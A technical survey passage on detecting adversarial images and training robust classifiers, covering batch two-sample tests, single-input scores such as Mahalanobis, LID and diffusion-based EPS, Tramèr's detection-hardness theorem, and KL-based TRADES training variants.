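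VD is less reliable on other networks. Against PGD at 4/255 on a wider network, WideResNet-28, its power with 50 queries was 0.321, below SAMMD's 0.367, while PCD reached 0.937 and USAD 0.959. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the results for ResNet-50 at the same budget were:

| Attack | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 0.953 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
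| C&W | 0.491 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FGSM | 0.402 | 0.931 | 0.516 | 0.966 |
| PGD | 0.450 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.994 |

For a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, PCD and USAD detected every ImageNet batch even at 1/255, while VD had a power of only 0.643 against FGSM at 8/255. The pattern reversed on CIFAR-10 for attacks limited by the total size of the change, summed over all pixels. At the smallest limit tested, VD had a power of 0.977 and PCD 0.231. The reason to combine the statistics is therefore that networks and attacks vary, since a single statistic may do just as well on any one of them.

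USAD also detected attacks made for other networks. When the researchers attacked WideResNet-28 with AutoAttack but computed features with ResNet-18, SAMMD's power fell to 0.387, while USAD's stayed at 1.000. SAMMD had earlier succeeded across two networks, but their designs were closely related.

In a video experiment, Zhou and colleagues attacked 65 clips of people applying eye make-up or doing archery. They compared 40 natural frames with 40 adversarial frames and detected 81.5% of the attacks, with no false alarms. However, a permutation test requires independent frames, and neighbouring frames are far from independent, so this result is weak evidence of how often the test would raise false alarms on ordinary video.

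PCD is the part that takes the most computation, because every image must pass through the network once for each noisy copy. On CIFAR-10 with 50 queries, a test took 0.016 seconds with VD, 0.024 with SAMMD and 0.132 with USAD. On ImageNet, USAD took 0.772 seconds. In a separate test with 10 queries, halving the number of noisy copies to 100 left PCD's power at 0.50 and cut the total time from 0.643 to 0.374 seconds. With 50 copies, power dropped to 0.348.

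### Batches that are mostly natural

An attacker can hide adversarial inputs among natural ones. The next table shows how often each test flagged a batch of 50 images as the share of natural images rose, using the same attack and network as the first table. The last column gives the Type I error.

| Test | 0% natural | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
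| MMDAgg | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.548 | 0.096 | 0.050 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.908 | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| MMD-DUAL | 1.000 | 0.806 | 0.274 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| PCD | 0.996 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |

With 80% natural images, only VD and USAD did clearly better than chance, and VD alone had more than twice the power of USAD. PCD had almost no signal left, so including it mainly added noise.

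Mixing can help VD in one respect. If a fraction η of the batch follows an adversarial distribution A and the rest follows P, the spread of the batch is

V = (1 − η)V_P + ηV_A + η(1 − η) MMD²(P, A).

The last term appears because a batch drawn from two separate groups is more spread out than the weighted average of the two groups' spreads. Suppose A is a translated copy of P with a squared MMD of 0.5. VD can't detect a batch drawn entirely from A, but in a batch with 20% adversarial inputs the spread rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08. The terms can also cancel. If the squared MMD is still 0.5 but A's spread is 0.4 smaller than P's, the batch with 20% adversarial inputs has the same spread as natural data.

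Zhou and colleagues show that, for a given signal strength, halving the adversarial fraction requires about four times the effective sample size, which is nm/(n + m) for n reference inputs and m queries. The effective sample size can't exceed n. With 100 reference images, increasing the number of queries from 50 to 1,000 only raises it from 33 to 91.

That limit shows in their results for PGD at 8/255 with 100 reference images:

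| Adversarial share | USAD, 50 queries | USAD, 1,000 queries | MMD-DUAL, 1,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.961 | 0.578 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.396 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.033 |

No test was useful at 2%. A defender could improve these results by collecting more natural images. With 1,000 reference images and 1,000 queries, the effective sample size would be 500 instead of 91.

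Once the test flags a mixed batch, the defender can calculate how much each query contributes to VD and PCD and inspect the largest contributors first. The guarantee on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole, so a high ranking doesn't prove that a particular image is adversarial.

### Attackers who target the statistics

For adaptive evaluation, Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. The attacker maximised the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. The table gives test power at a budget of 4/255, with a separate attack on each statistic.

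| Statistic | Ordinary PGD, 10 queries | Adaptive, 10 queries | Adaptive, 50 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.914 |
| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.614 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 |

VD is easy to evade because the attacker only has to match one number, the average similarity within the batch. USAD is harder to evade because the attacker has to keep both the spread and the response to noise close to their values for natural data.

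But this attacker may be weak. Its objective sums the classifier's loss over all images and subtracts the statistic once, with no tunable weight, and the paper's iterative attacks take only five steps. A separate experiment used an adaptive C&W attack with 200 steps per image and an explicit penalty for detection. Against that attack, USAD detected only 44.8% of batches of 50, and PCD detected 41.5%. A recent detector that scores inputs individually detected none of the images.

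The two attacks also make changes of different sizes. The C&W attack minimises the Euclidean length of the change, which averaged 0.072, whereas a change of 4/255 in every pixel value has length 0.87. The smaller changes may therefore explain part of the drop in power. They were still enough to fool the classifier, so a defender can't assume that the power of 1.000 against the five-step attacker holds in general.

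### False alarms from harmless changes

New lighting or a different mix of subjects can also change the spread or stability of the features, and the test can flag such a change even when no one meant harm.

Zhou and colleagues tested PCD and VD on the natural images of CIFAR-10.1. With 100 reference images and 50 queries, PCD flagged 7.77% of CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.75%, against an intended rate of 5%. Both flagged every batch of PGD images at 4/255. When they raised the thresholds to flag only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD still detected 99.57% of the PGD batches and VD detected 99.93%.

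These rates apply to batches of 50. Larger batches help to find diluted attacks, but if the harmless change alters the spread or stability at all, the test will also flag that change more often, and almost always with enough data. The deep-kernel test described earlier rejected CIFAR-10.1 74% of the time with about 1,000 images.

Distribution closeness testing is designed for this problem. Its null hypothesis is that the discrepancy is no larger than a chosen tolerance, instead of exactly zero. A permutation test can't set the threshold, because two distributions that differ slightly are not interchangeable even when the null hypothesis is true. Zhou, Peng and colleagues use a normal approximation for the case where the discrepancy equals the tolerance. Their measure, for a kernel whose largest value is 1, is

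NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − ‖μ_P‖² − ‖μ_Q‖²),

which gives more weight to a difference between tightly clustered distributions. One can set the tolerance from a pair of datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. The USAD paper suggests extending VD and PCD in the same way but leaves the formal test to future work. Such a test would also give an attacker room to stay within the tolerance.

### Topological and image–text statistics

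Properties other than the mean can also distinguish adversarial inputs from natural ones. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) examines which parts of a network are strongly connected while it processes an input. It uses persistent homology, a technique from topology that records how connected groups in a graph merge as the threshold for connection strength is lowered. If connections of strength 0.9 and 0.2 link three units, two of them join at a threshold of 0.9, and the third stays separate until the threshold falls to 0.2. Groups that persist over a wide range of thresholds count as robust features of the computation.

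The 2017 method looks for inputs whose most persistent groups don't match the class the network predicts. According to the paper, detection should improve as the distortion grows, so small perturbations remain the hard case, as they do for MMD and USAD.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) detects adversarial images without access to the attacked classifier. It uses CLIP, a separate model trained to give an image and its matching text similar representations, to measure how similar an image is to a set of text prompts. For the prompts it selected, the scores clearly separated natural from adversarial images under most attacks. Images from C&W and DeepFool, which both search for the smallest change that causes an error, were the hardest to distinguish from natural ones. The method scores each image separately, but a defender could use a permutation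 test to compare the scores of a query batch with those of natural images.

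## Measuring how far a single input lies from natural data

A website that screens uploaded pictures usually has to accept or refuse each one as it arrives. *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this problem from the two-sample test. The defender still has many natural inputs, but has to decide whether each new input comes from the same distribution. The detector scores how unusual the input is among natural inputs and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

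Researchers usually summarise such a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random natural one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise in use. For example, if 100 of 100,000 uploads are adversarial, a detector that flags all of those and 5% of the natural uploads also raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

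A permutation test against natural inputs turns any score into a valid p-value, even for a single query, as long as those inputs were not used to build the score.

### Three scores on a classifier's features

The earliest of these scores rest on the out-of-distribution view described earlier, that attacks push inputs off the thin region of natural data, often called the data manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, look for such inputs by estimating the density of the training data around them. With semantic features g and a Gaussian kernel k, the kernel density score is

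KD(x) = average of k(g(x), g(x′)), over training inputs x′ of the class predicted for x.

This is the value, at the input, of the predicted class's mean embedding, the function that MMD uses to compare two distributions. A low value means that the input resembles few training examples of that class.

The density score works badly if the attack moves the features close to those of the wrong class, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. Feinman and colleagues therefore add a measure of uncertainty based on dropout, which switches off random units in the network. The defender runs the same input several times with different units switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. A logistic regression on the density and the uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.926.

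The kernel density score treats all directions in feature space alike. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance instead, which measures a deviation relative to how much natural features vary in that direction. They compute the mean μ_c of the features for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for the deviations from these means, shared by all classes. The squared distance is then

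D²(x) = min (g(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − μ_c), over all classes c.

Take two features, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, and two classes with means (0, 0) and (4, 4). The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the first mean in Euclidean distance. But the features usually rise and fall together, so the second point is much more unusual:

| Point | Squared Euclidean distance to (0, 0) | Squared Mahalanobis distance to (0, 0) | Squared Mahalanobis distance to (4, 4) | D² |
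| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.05 | 9.47 | 1.05 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 20 | 36.8 | 20 |

If the features of the first class are Gaussian, about 59% of its natural inputs lie further out than (1, 1), but only one in 22,000 lies further out than (1, −1).

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by showing that if the features in each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form that the last layer of a standard classifier computes. Other feature distributions lead to the same form, so this doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Better evidence is that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the original classifier.

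Two additions improve detection. The defender nudges each input slightly closer to the nearest class, which separated natural from abnormal inputs more clearly in experiments. The defender also computes the distance at several layers and combines the results with weights learned from examples. At a threshold that accepted 95% of natural CIFAR-10 images, the method detected 95.8% of C&W images, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier score.

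An attacker who understands the method can aim for the mean of the wrong class. In the example, an attacked input whose features land on (4, 4) has a distance of 0 and looks more natural than any real image. With 500 Gaussian features, natural inputs have squared distances of around 500, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a distance of 0 would be extremely suspicious, but a detector that flags only large distances would miss it.

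The earlier score in that comparison was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues had proposed for adversarial inputs in 2018. If data fill m dimensions evenly around a point, the number of neighbours within distance r grows like rᵐ. One can therefore estimate m from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = 1 / (average of log(r_k/rᵢ), over the k neighbours).

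Suppose four training inputs lie on a line in the plane, at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. A query at position 0 has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its LID is 1.7. If an attack moves the query 5 units off the line, the distances become 5.1, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.4, and the LID rises to 8.1. The LID exceeds the plane's two dimensions because the formula uses only the ratios between distances, and from far away all the neighbours are about equally distant. An unusually high LID can therefore indicate that an input has left the region where natural data lie.

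LID and Mahalanobis features caused the excessive false alarms mentioned earlier when they were used in a batch test. Gao and colleagues attribute these to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation. Sensitivity alone can't be the reason, because two natural samples that pass through the same fixed extractor still have the same distribution. A possible cause is that the reference images, unlike the queries, had been used to fit the class means or had served as neighbours. Training images lie closer to means computed from them than new images do.

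### A score from a diffusion model

All three scores depend on the classifier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Other defences use such models to clean attacked inputs. In training, the model learns the gradient of the log density of noisy natural images. For a standard normal distribution, the gradient at x is −x, so it points towards the centre and its length grows with distance from the centre.

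The gradient at a single noise level was unreliable. It tended to be larger for adversarial images, but the values overlapped with those of natural images, and the result depended heavily on the noise level. The expected perturbation score (EPS) therefore averages over many levels:

S(x) = average of ∇ log p_t(x_t), over noise levels t from 0 to T,

where x_t is the image with noise added at level t, and p_t is the density of natural images with that much noise. Of the 1,000 levels in the diffusion model, the method uses the first 20 for CIFAR-10 and the first 50 for ImageNet. S(x) has as many entries as the image. The defender computes it for a set of natural images and for the query, then measures the MMD between the two sets, although one of them has only one member.

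With a Gaussian kernel, this MMD varies between queries only through the average similarity between the query's S and the S of each natural image. It therefore ranks queries exactly as a kernel density score would. It differs from the 2017 method in comparing gradients from a diffusion model instead of a classifier's features.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that EPS separates natural from adversarial data if natural images follow an isotropic Gaussian. In that case, the gradient is a linear function of the image, so its average over noise is the image, centred and rescaled. The theorem therefore can't explain why EPS should work better than raw pixels. Any advantage has to come from what the diffusion model has learned about real photographs.

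The advantage was large on ImageNet, with 500 natural and 500 adversarial images and a budget of 4/255. The table gives the AUROC for attacks on ResNet-50, the network used to build the first three detectors, and for attacks on a deeper network, ResNet-101.

| Score | PGD on ResNet-50 | AutoAttack on ResNet-50 | PGD on ResNet-101 | AutoAttack on ResNet-101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density | 0.972 | 0.932 | 0.600 | 0.770 |
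| LID | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.763 | 0.797 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.770 | 0.788 |
| Size of the gradient at one noise level | 0.897 | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.911 |
| EPS with MMD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The classifier-based scores lost much of their accuracy when the attack targeted a different network, but the diffusion-based scores hardly changed. The direction of S(x) matters as well as its length. Against one Euclidean-norm attack, the length of S(x) alone gave an AUROC of 0.717, while the MMD on the full vector gave 1.000.

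The iterative attacks were weak in that they took only five steps. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that newer attacks use generative models to produce more natural-looking changes, which are harder for current detectors to catch.

### Why robust detection is hard

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten early detectors and concluded that the properties their designers had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use.

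*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. A classifier that can reject inputs is robust on a natural input x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either rejects it or gives the correct label. Tramèr proves that anyone who has such a classifier can build one that never rejects and is at least as accurate at budget ε/2.

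The new classifier runs the detector on the incoming input x̂ and returns the label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. (If there is none, it guesses.)

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and so at most ε from x. The detector is robust on x up to distance ε, so the label it gives that input is correct.

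Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver gets the codeword 000 or 111 if no bits flip. Flipping one or two bits can't turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors, but picking the nearest codeword corrects only one.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects natural inputs near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on natural data falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

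Neither construction is practical, because it requires an exhaustive search around every suspicious image. But the search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, more than a lack of computation, is what limits robust classifiers. If so, an impressive detection result should be as surprising as the classification result it implies. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best known at the time. The three scores on classifier features were among the 12:

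| Score | Data and budget ε | Claimed accuracy at ε, with rejection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST, Euclidean norm 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, largest change 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

The likely explanation is that most of these papers tested a few fixed attacks, while the theorem covers every possible attack within the budget. A detector can catch all the PGD images in an experiment without being robust in Tramèr's sense. Even some adaptive evaluations failed the check. One paper reported good results for its detector on MNIST against changes of Euclidean length 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker with that budget could replace a 3 with a real 8.

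Results for detectors with a mathematical guarantee are consistent with the theorem. The best certified classifier that Tramèr found for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The same check applies to EPS. If its AUROC of 1.000 on ImageNet at 4/255 held against every attack, it would imply a classifier that keeps nearly all its natural accuracy at 2/255. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 55% accuracy at 1/255, although ordinary networks label about three-quarters of the natural images correctly. A stronger, adaptive attack would probably lower the AUROC. The adaptive C&W attack by Zhou and colleagues, described in the previous section, evaded a recent single-input detector every time.

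Tramèr's theorem doesn't directly limit the batch tests of the earlier sections. The new classifier works by copying the label of an accepted neighbour, and batch tests don't accept or reject individual images.

### Do adversarial inputs lie off the manifold?

As the earlier toy example showed, no score computed from the input alone can detect an attack that turns one natural input into another. Such scores can work only if attacks on real classifiers usually produce inputs that lie where natural images don't.

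Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, show how much room there is for this. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the sampled set with the participation ratio,

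(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes of the data. Three axes with variances 1, 1 and 0 give 2, and variances of 1, 0.01 and 0 give 1.02.

For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the set of inputs confidently assigned to each class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the natural images of a class had a dimension of about 10. A second method, based on the distances to the two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's set and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the network's set had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Almost all inputs that the network confidently classifies as a cat therefore look nothing like a cat to a person.

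Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples exist. A set with nearly full dimension passes close to every point, so any image is near one classified as "cat". In their simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to a random ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, four times the 1.74 that an attack with a budget of 8/255 can cover. The simplified model gives the right trend but doesn't explain why such small attacks succeed.

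A comparison of 18 networks supports the trend. Networks with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, and their sets were further from a typical image. These are correlations. Even the most robust networks had sets far larger than the natural ones.

The result means that a detector can't treat a network's confidence as evidence that an input is natural. It also means that an attack has plenty of off-manifold space to end up in, where density scores could detect it. However, the samples began as noise, so they don't show where an attack that starts from a photograph will end up.

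The same measurements raise a problem for detectors based on CLIP's image–text similarity, such as the one described earlier. Photographs typically reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a simple description. Salvatore and colleagues found a set of more than 135,000 dimensions in which images had a similarity of 0.6, and the set was just as large when the text was gibberish. An attacker with access to CLIP could probably adjust its similarity scores by making very small changes to an image.

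### Comparing neighbourhoods in two spaces

An attack makes small changes to an image's pixels that cause large changes in its features. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, use this mismatch by checking whether an input has similar surroundings in two spaces. One is a network's feature space, and the other contains the image after "prime quantization", which turns each pixel value into an integer and rounds it to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether to round down or up. With two decimal digits, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

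The ordinary Wasserstein distance can't compare points in two different spaces, because there is no distance from a feature vector to an image. The Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance compares the distances within each space instead:

GW² = min (average of (d(x, x′) − d(y, y′))²), over all ways of matching the points,

where (x, y) and (x′, y′) are two independently drawn matched pairs. Suppose one space has two points that are 1 apart, and the other has two points that are 3 apart. The best matching pairs each point with one partner. Half the time both draws give the same pair and the difference is 0. Otherwise it is (1 − 3)² = 4, so GW² is 2.

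The detector computes three numbers from each image's nearest neighbours and the same three from a fixed set of cluster centres: the GW distance between the positions in the two spaces, the GW distance between the labels, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the labels. A trained classifier then uses these six numbers to predict whether the image is adversarial.

On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate for 12 of 13 kinds of altered image. For AutoAttack it reached 97.9%, compared with 68.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Accuracy was lowest for Gaussian blur, at 85.7%, because blur changes both spaces in similar ways. In a second comparison, the new detector had F1 scores (which combine missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.93 to 0.98. EPS, usually the strongest competitor, scored 0.89 to 0.96.

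The prime numbers probably contribute less than the paper suggests. In its main example, which uses four decimal digits, neighbouring primes are at most 36 units apart, so rounding changes a pixel value by less than 0.0036, which is smaller than one of the 255 steps in which images are normally stored. The second space is therefore almost the same as ordinary pixel space, and the secret bits conceal very little. Kaul and colleagues report that the detector was still 84–90% accurate against attackers who knew everything except those bits. They don't report its accuracy against attackers who also know the bits.

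The "provable" in the title also needs qualification. The central theorem guarantees a gap between the GW distances of natural and adversarial inputs, but the guaranteed gap is the larger of a calculated value and zero, so no positive gap is guaranteed when that value is negative. The theorem also assumes that the network's features respond to small changes in a particular way, and it covers only the nearest neighbours, not the cluster centres. By Tramèr's argument, a guarantee that held for every attack would also yield a robust classifier.

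### Text and prompts

The same scores apply to text once a language model has turned it into a vector of features. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022) adapted LID to these features and added a second detector that combines distances from several representations of a text. On film reviews, these methods gave the best results then known against attacks that alter characters, words or phrases. On sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, they did so only against attacks on words and phrases.

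Tramèr's theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the number of replaced words. A detector robust to four replacements would therefore give a classifier robust to two. For a 200-word review and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this classifier would search about 50 trillion texts.

Prompts to language models fit this framework less well. An attacker who wants a model to produce harmful output can write a prompt from scratch, so there may be no natural original nearby and no budget ε. A score can still measure how unusual the prompt is, but people write many unusual prompts for harmless reasons, and an attacker can phrase a harmful request in ordinary language.

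## Divergence between a model's predictions on natural and perturbed inputs

Unlike a defender who screens incoming inputs, a developer training a classifier has both the natural input x and its perturbed copy x̃, and can compare the model's predictions for each pair. The developer measures the average of D(p(x), p(x̃)) over the training inputs, where p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x and D is a divergence between two such lists.

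This divergence compares the predictions for each input and its perturbed copy, so it can be large even when the two collections of predictions are identical. Suppose a model gives the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for one image and (0.1, 0.9) for another, and an attack swaps the two predictions. The collection of predictions is unchanged, so any distance between the collections before and after the attack is zero, but the KL divergence within each pair is 0.8 × log 9, or 1.76. If the paired predictions are close on average, however, the two collections must also be close in Wasserstein distance W1, because the pairing is a transport plan and W1 is therefore at most the average distance within the pairs.

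The paired divergence doesn't involve the labels, so a training objective also needs a term that rewards correct answers.

### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive an objective with both terms. They start from the robust error, the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Some of these inputs are already misclassified without any perturbation, and their share is the natural error. The model classifies the rest correctly, but they lie within ε of a decision boundary, and their share is the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so

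robust error = natural error + boundary error.

One CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%, so its natural error was 15.08% and its boundary error was 28.31%.

Reducing either natural or robust error can increase the other. The paper's toy example divides a line into strips of width ε whose true labels alternate. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of only 50%. The example is extreme because the true label changes within the perturbation budget, so robust error counts a correct change in prediction as a mistake.

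Gradient descent can't minimise either error directly, because small changes to the parameters leave both unchanged until an answer flips. The method therefore uses a smooth surrogate loss φ. With two classes, −1 and +1, the classifier computes a score f(x) and answers with its sign. The logistic loss φ(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)) decreases as a grows and equals 1 at a = 0. The average of φ(f(x)y) replaces the natural error, and the average of

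max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ), over all x′ in the ε-ball around x,

replaces the boundary error, where λ is a positive constant. If a boundary lies within ε of x, then for some x′ the product f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative, and the loss is at least 1. The average is therefore never smaller than the boundary error.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove that their overall bound on the robust error can't be improved for every distribution at once. They also test the bound on the MNIST digits 1 and 3, and describe the gap between it and the true robust error as very small. The gap was 0.006–0.007, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

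For more than two classes they replace φ with the cross-entropy loss, which they describe as a heuristic. The method is called TRADES, and *SORA* (2026) gives the form that most later work uses, with a KL penalty:

average of [ −log p_y(x) + β max KL(p(x)‖p(x′)) ], with the maximum over all x′ in the ε-ball,

where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class and β = 1/λ is the weight of the penalty.

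### One training step

On CIFAR-10, a training step works as follows:

1. Take 128 natural images with their labels and compute the model's predictions.
2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Without this noise the attack could not start, because KL is at its minimum at x′ = x and its gradient there is zero.
3. Change each pixel value of the copy by 0.007 in the direction that increases KL(p(x)‖p(x′)), then move any value that has left the budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) back inside it. Do this ten times.
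4. Add the cross-entropy loss on the natural images to β times the KL divergence, and update the model's parameters once to reduce the sum.

Unlike the attack in ordinary adversarial training, this one doesn't use the true label, so unlabelled images can contribute to the penalty.

The update in step 4 affects both predictions. Suppose the model gives (0.9, 0.1) for the natural image and (0.6, 0.4) for the perturbed one. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the first class's logit is −0.3 for the perturbed image and +0.16 for the natural one. Gradient descent makes the model more confident on the perturbed image and less confident on the natural one, which is one way the penalty can reduce clean accuracy.

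### The direction of the KL divergence

For the same two predictions, KL divergence is 0.226 with the natural prediction first and 0.311 with the perturbed one first, while total variation is 0.3 in either order. Zhang, Xing and colleagues say the two predictions in their penalty can be swapped, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed prediction first.

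The direction of the KL divergence matters more when the model is confident. If the natural prediction is (0.999, 0.001) and the perturbed one is (0.5, 0.5), KL is 0.69 with the natural prediction first and 2.76 with the perturbed one first. As the natural prediction approaches certainty, the first value approaches log 2 and the second grows without limit. Two implementations with the same β can therefore apply very different penalties if they use different directions. *RegMix* (2025) adds KL terms in both directions to the adversarial loss and reports better robustness against standard and stronger attacks.

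### Alternatives to KL

The table gives the value of each divergence for the two pairs of predictions above, as well as its largest possible value.

| Divergence | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.999, 0.001) and (0.5, 0.5) | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL, natural prediction first | 0.226 | 0.685 | None |
| KL, perturbed prediction first | 0.311 | 2.761 | None |
| Total variation | 0.300 | 0.499 | 1 |
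| Squared error | 0.180 | 0.498 | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.693 |
| Squared Fisher–Rao distance | 0.527 | 2.273 | 9.870 |

The case for squared error comes from an objection to the usual definition of robustness. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out that ordinary adversarial training fits the prediction at x′ to the true class probabilities at x. If those probabilities change between x and x′, even a model that predicts them exactly at every input doesn't minimise the robust error. They propose comparing the prediction at x′ with the true probabilities at x′ instead.

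The true probabilities at x′ are unknown, but if the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, the old and new errors differ by at most C, the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ε-ball. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the inequality. For example, the divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) is 0.226, but the divergences from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25) and from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.6, 0.4) add up to only 0.122.

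Pang and colleagues found that training with plain distances worked poorly, so they use the squared Euclidean distance between the predictions, for which they prove a similar bound. But the new loss still compares the prediction at x′ with a target computed from x, so it doesn't remove the inconsistency that motivated it. A simpler reason it might help is that squared error never exceeds 2, so a few very bad predictions can't dominate the loss as they can with KL.

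Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence fits the same argument, because its square root is a distance. Pang and colleagues tested it in ordinary adversarial training, where the loss compares the perturbed prediction with the label, so the result may not carry over to the TRADES penalty. With an initial learning rate of 0.05 and a ten-step PGD attack, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
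| --- | --- | --- |
| KL | 83.21% | 51.52% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 81.27% | 51.85% |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | 55.27% | 41.86% |
| Squared error | 83.38% | 54.01% |

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, replace KL with the square of the Fisher–Rao distance,

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(pₖqₖ) ), summed over the classes k.

The Fisher–Rao distance d between two predictions is twice the angle between the unit vectors formed by the square roots of their probabilities. The argument for using d instead of KL is that KL approximates d²/2 only when the predictions are close, and an attack can move them far apart. In a small example with two Gaussian classes, varying the weight of the Fisher–Rao penalty reached all the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy, while TRADES missed some of them, including the one with the highest average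 of the two.

In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) keep KL but change how it acts during training. They prove that KL is equivalent to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy loss in which one prediction serves as a soft label for the other. In TRADES, the cross-entropy part moves the perturbed prediction and the squared-error part moves the natural one. The squared-error part compares the differences between class scores and weights each pair of classes by the product of their natural probabilities. This weight is 0.09 for probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) but only 0.001 for (0.999, 0.001), so the penalty barely moves a confident natural prediction.

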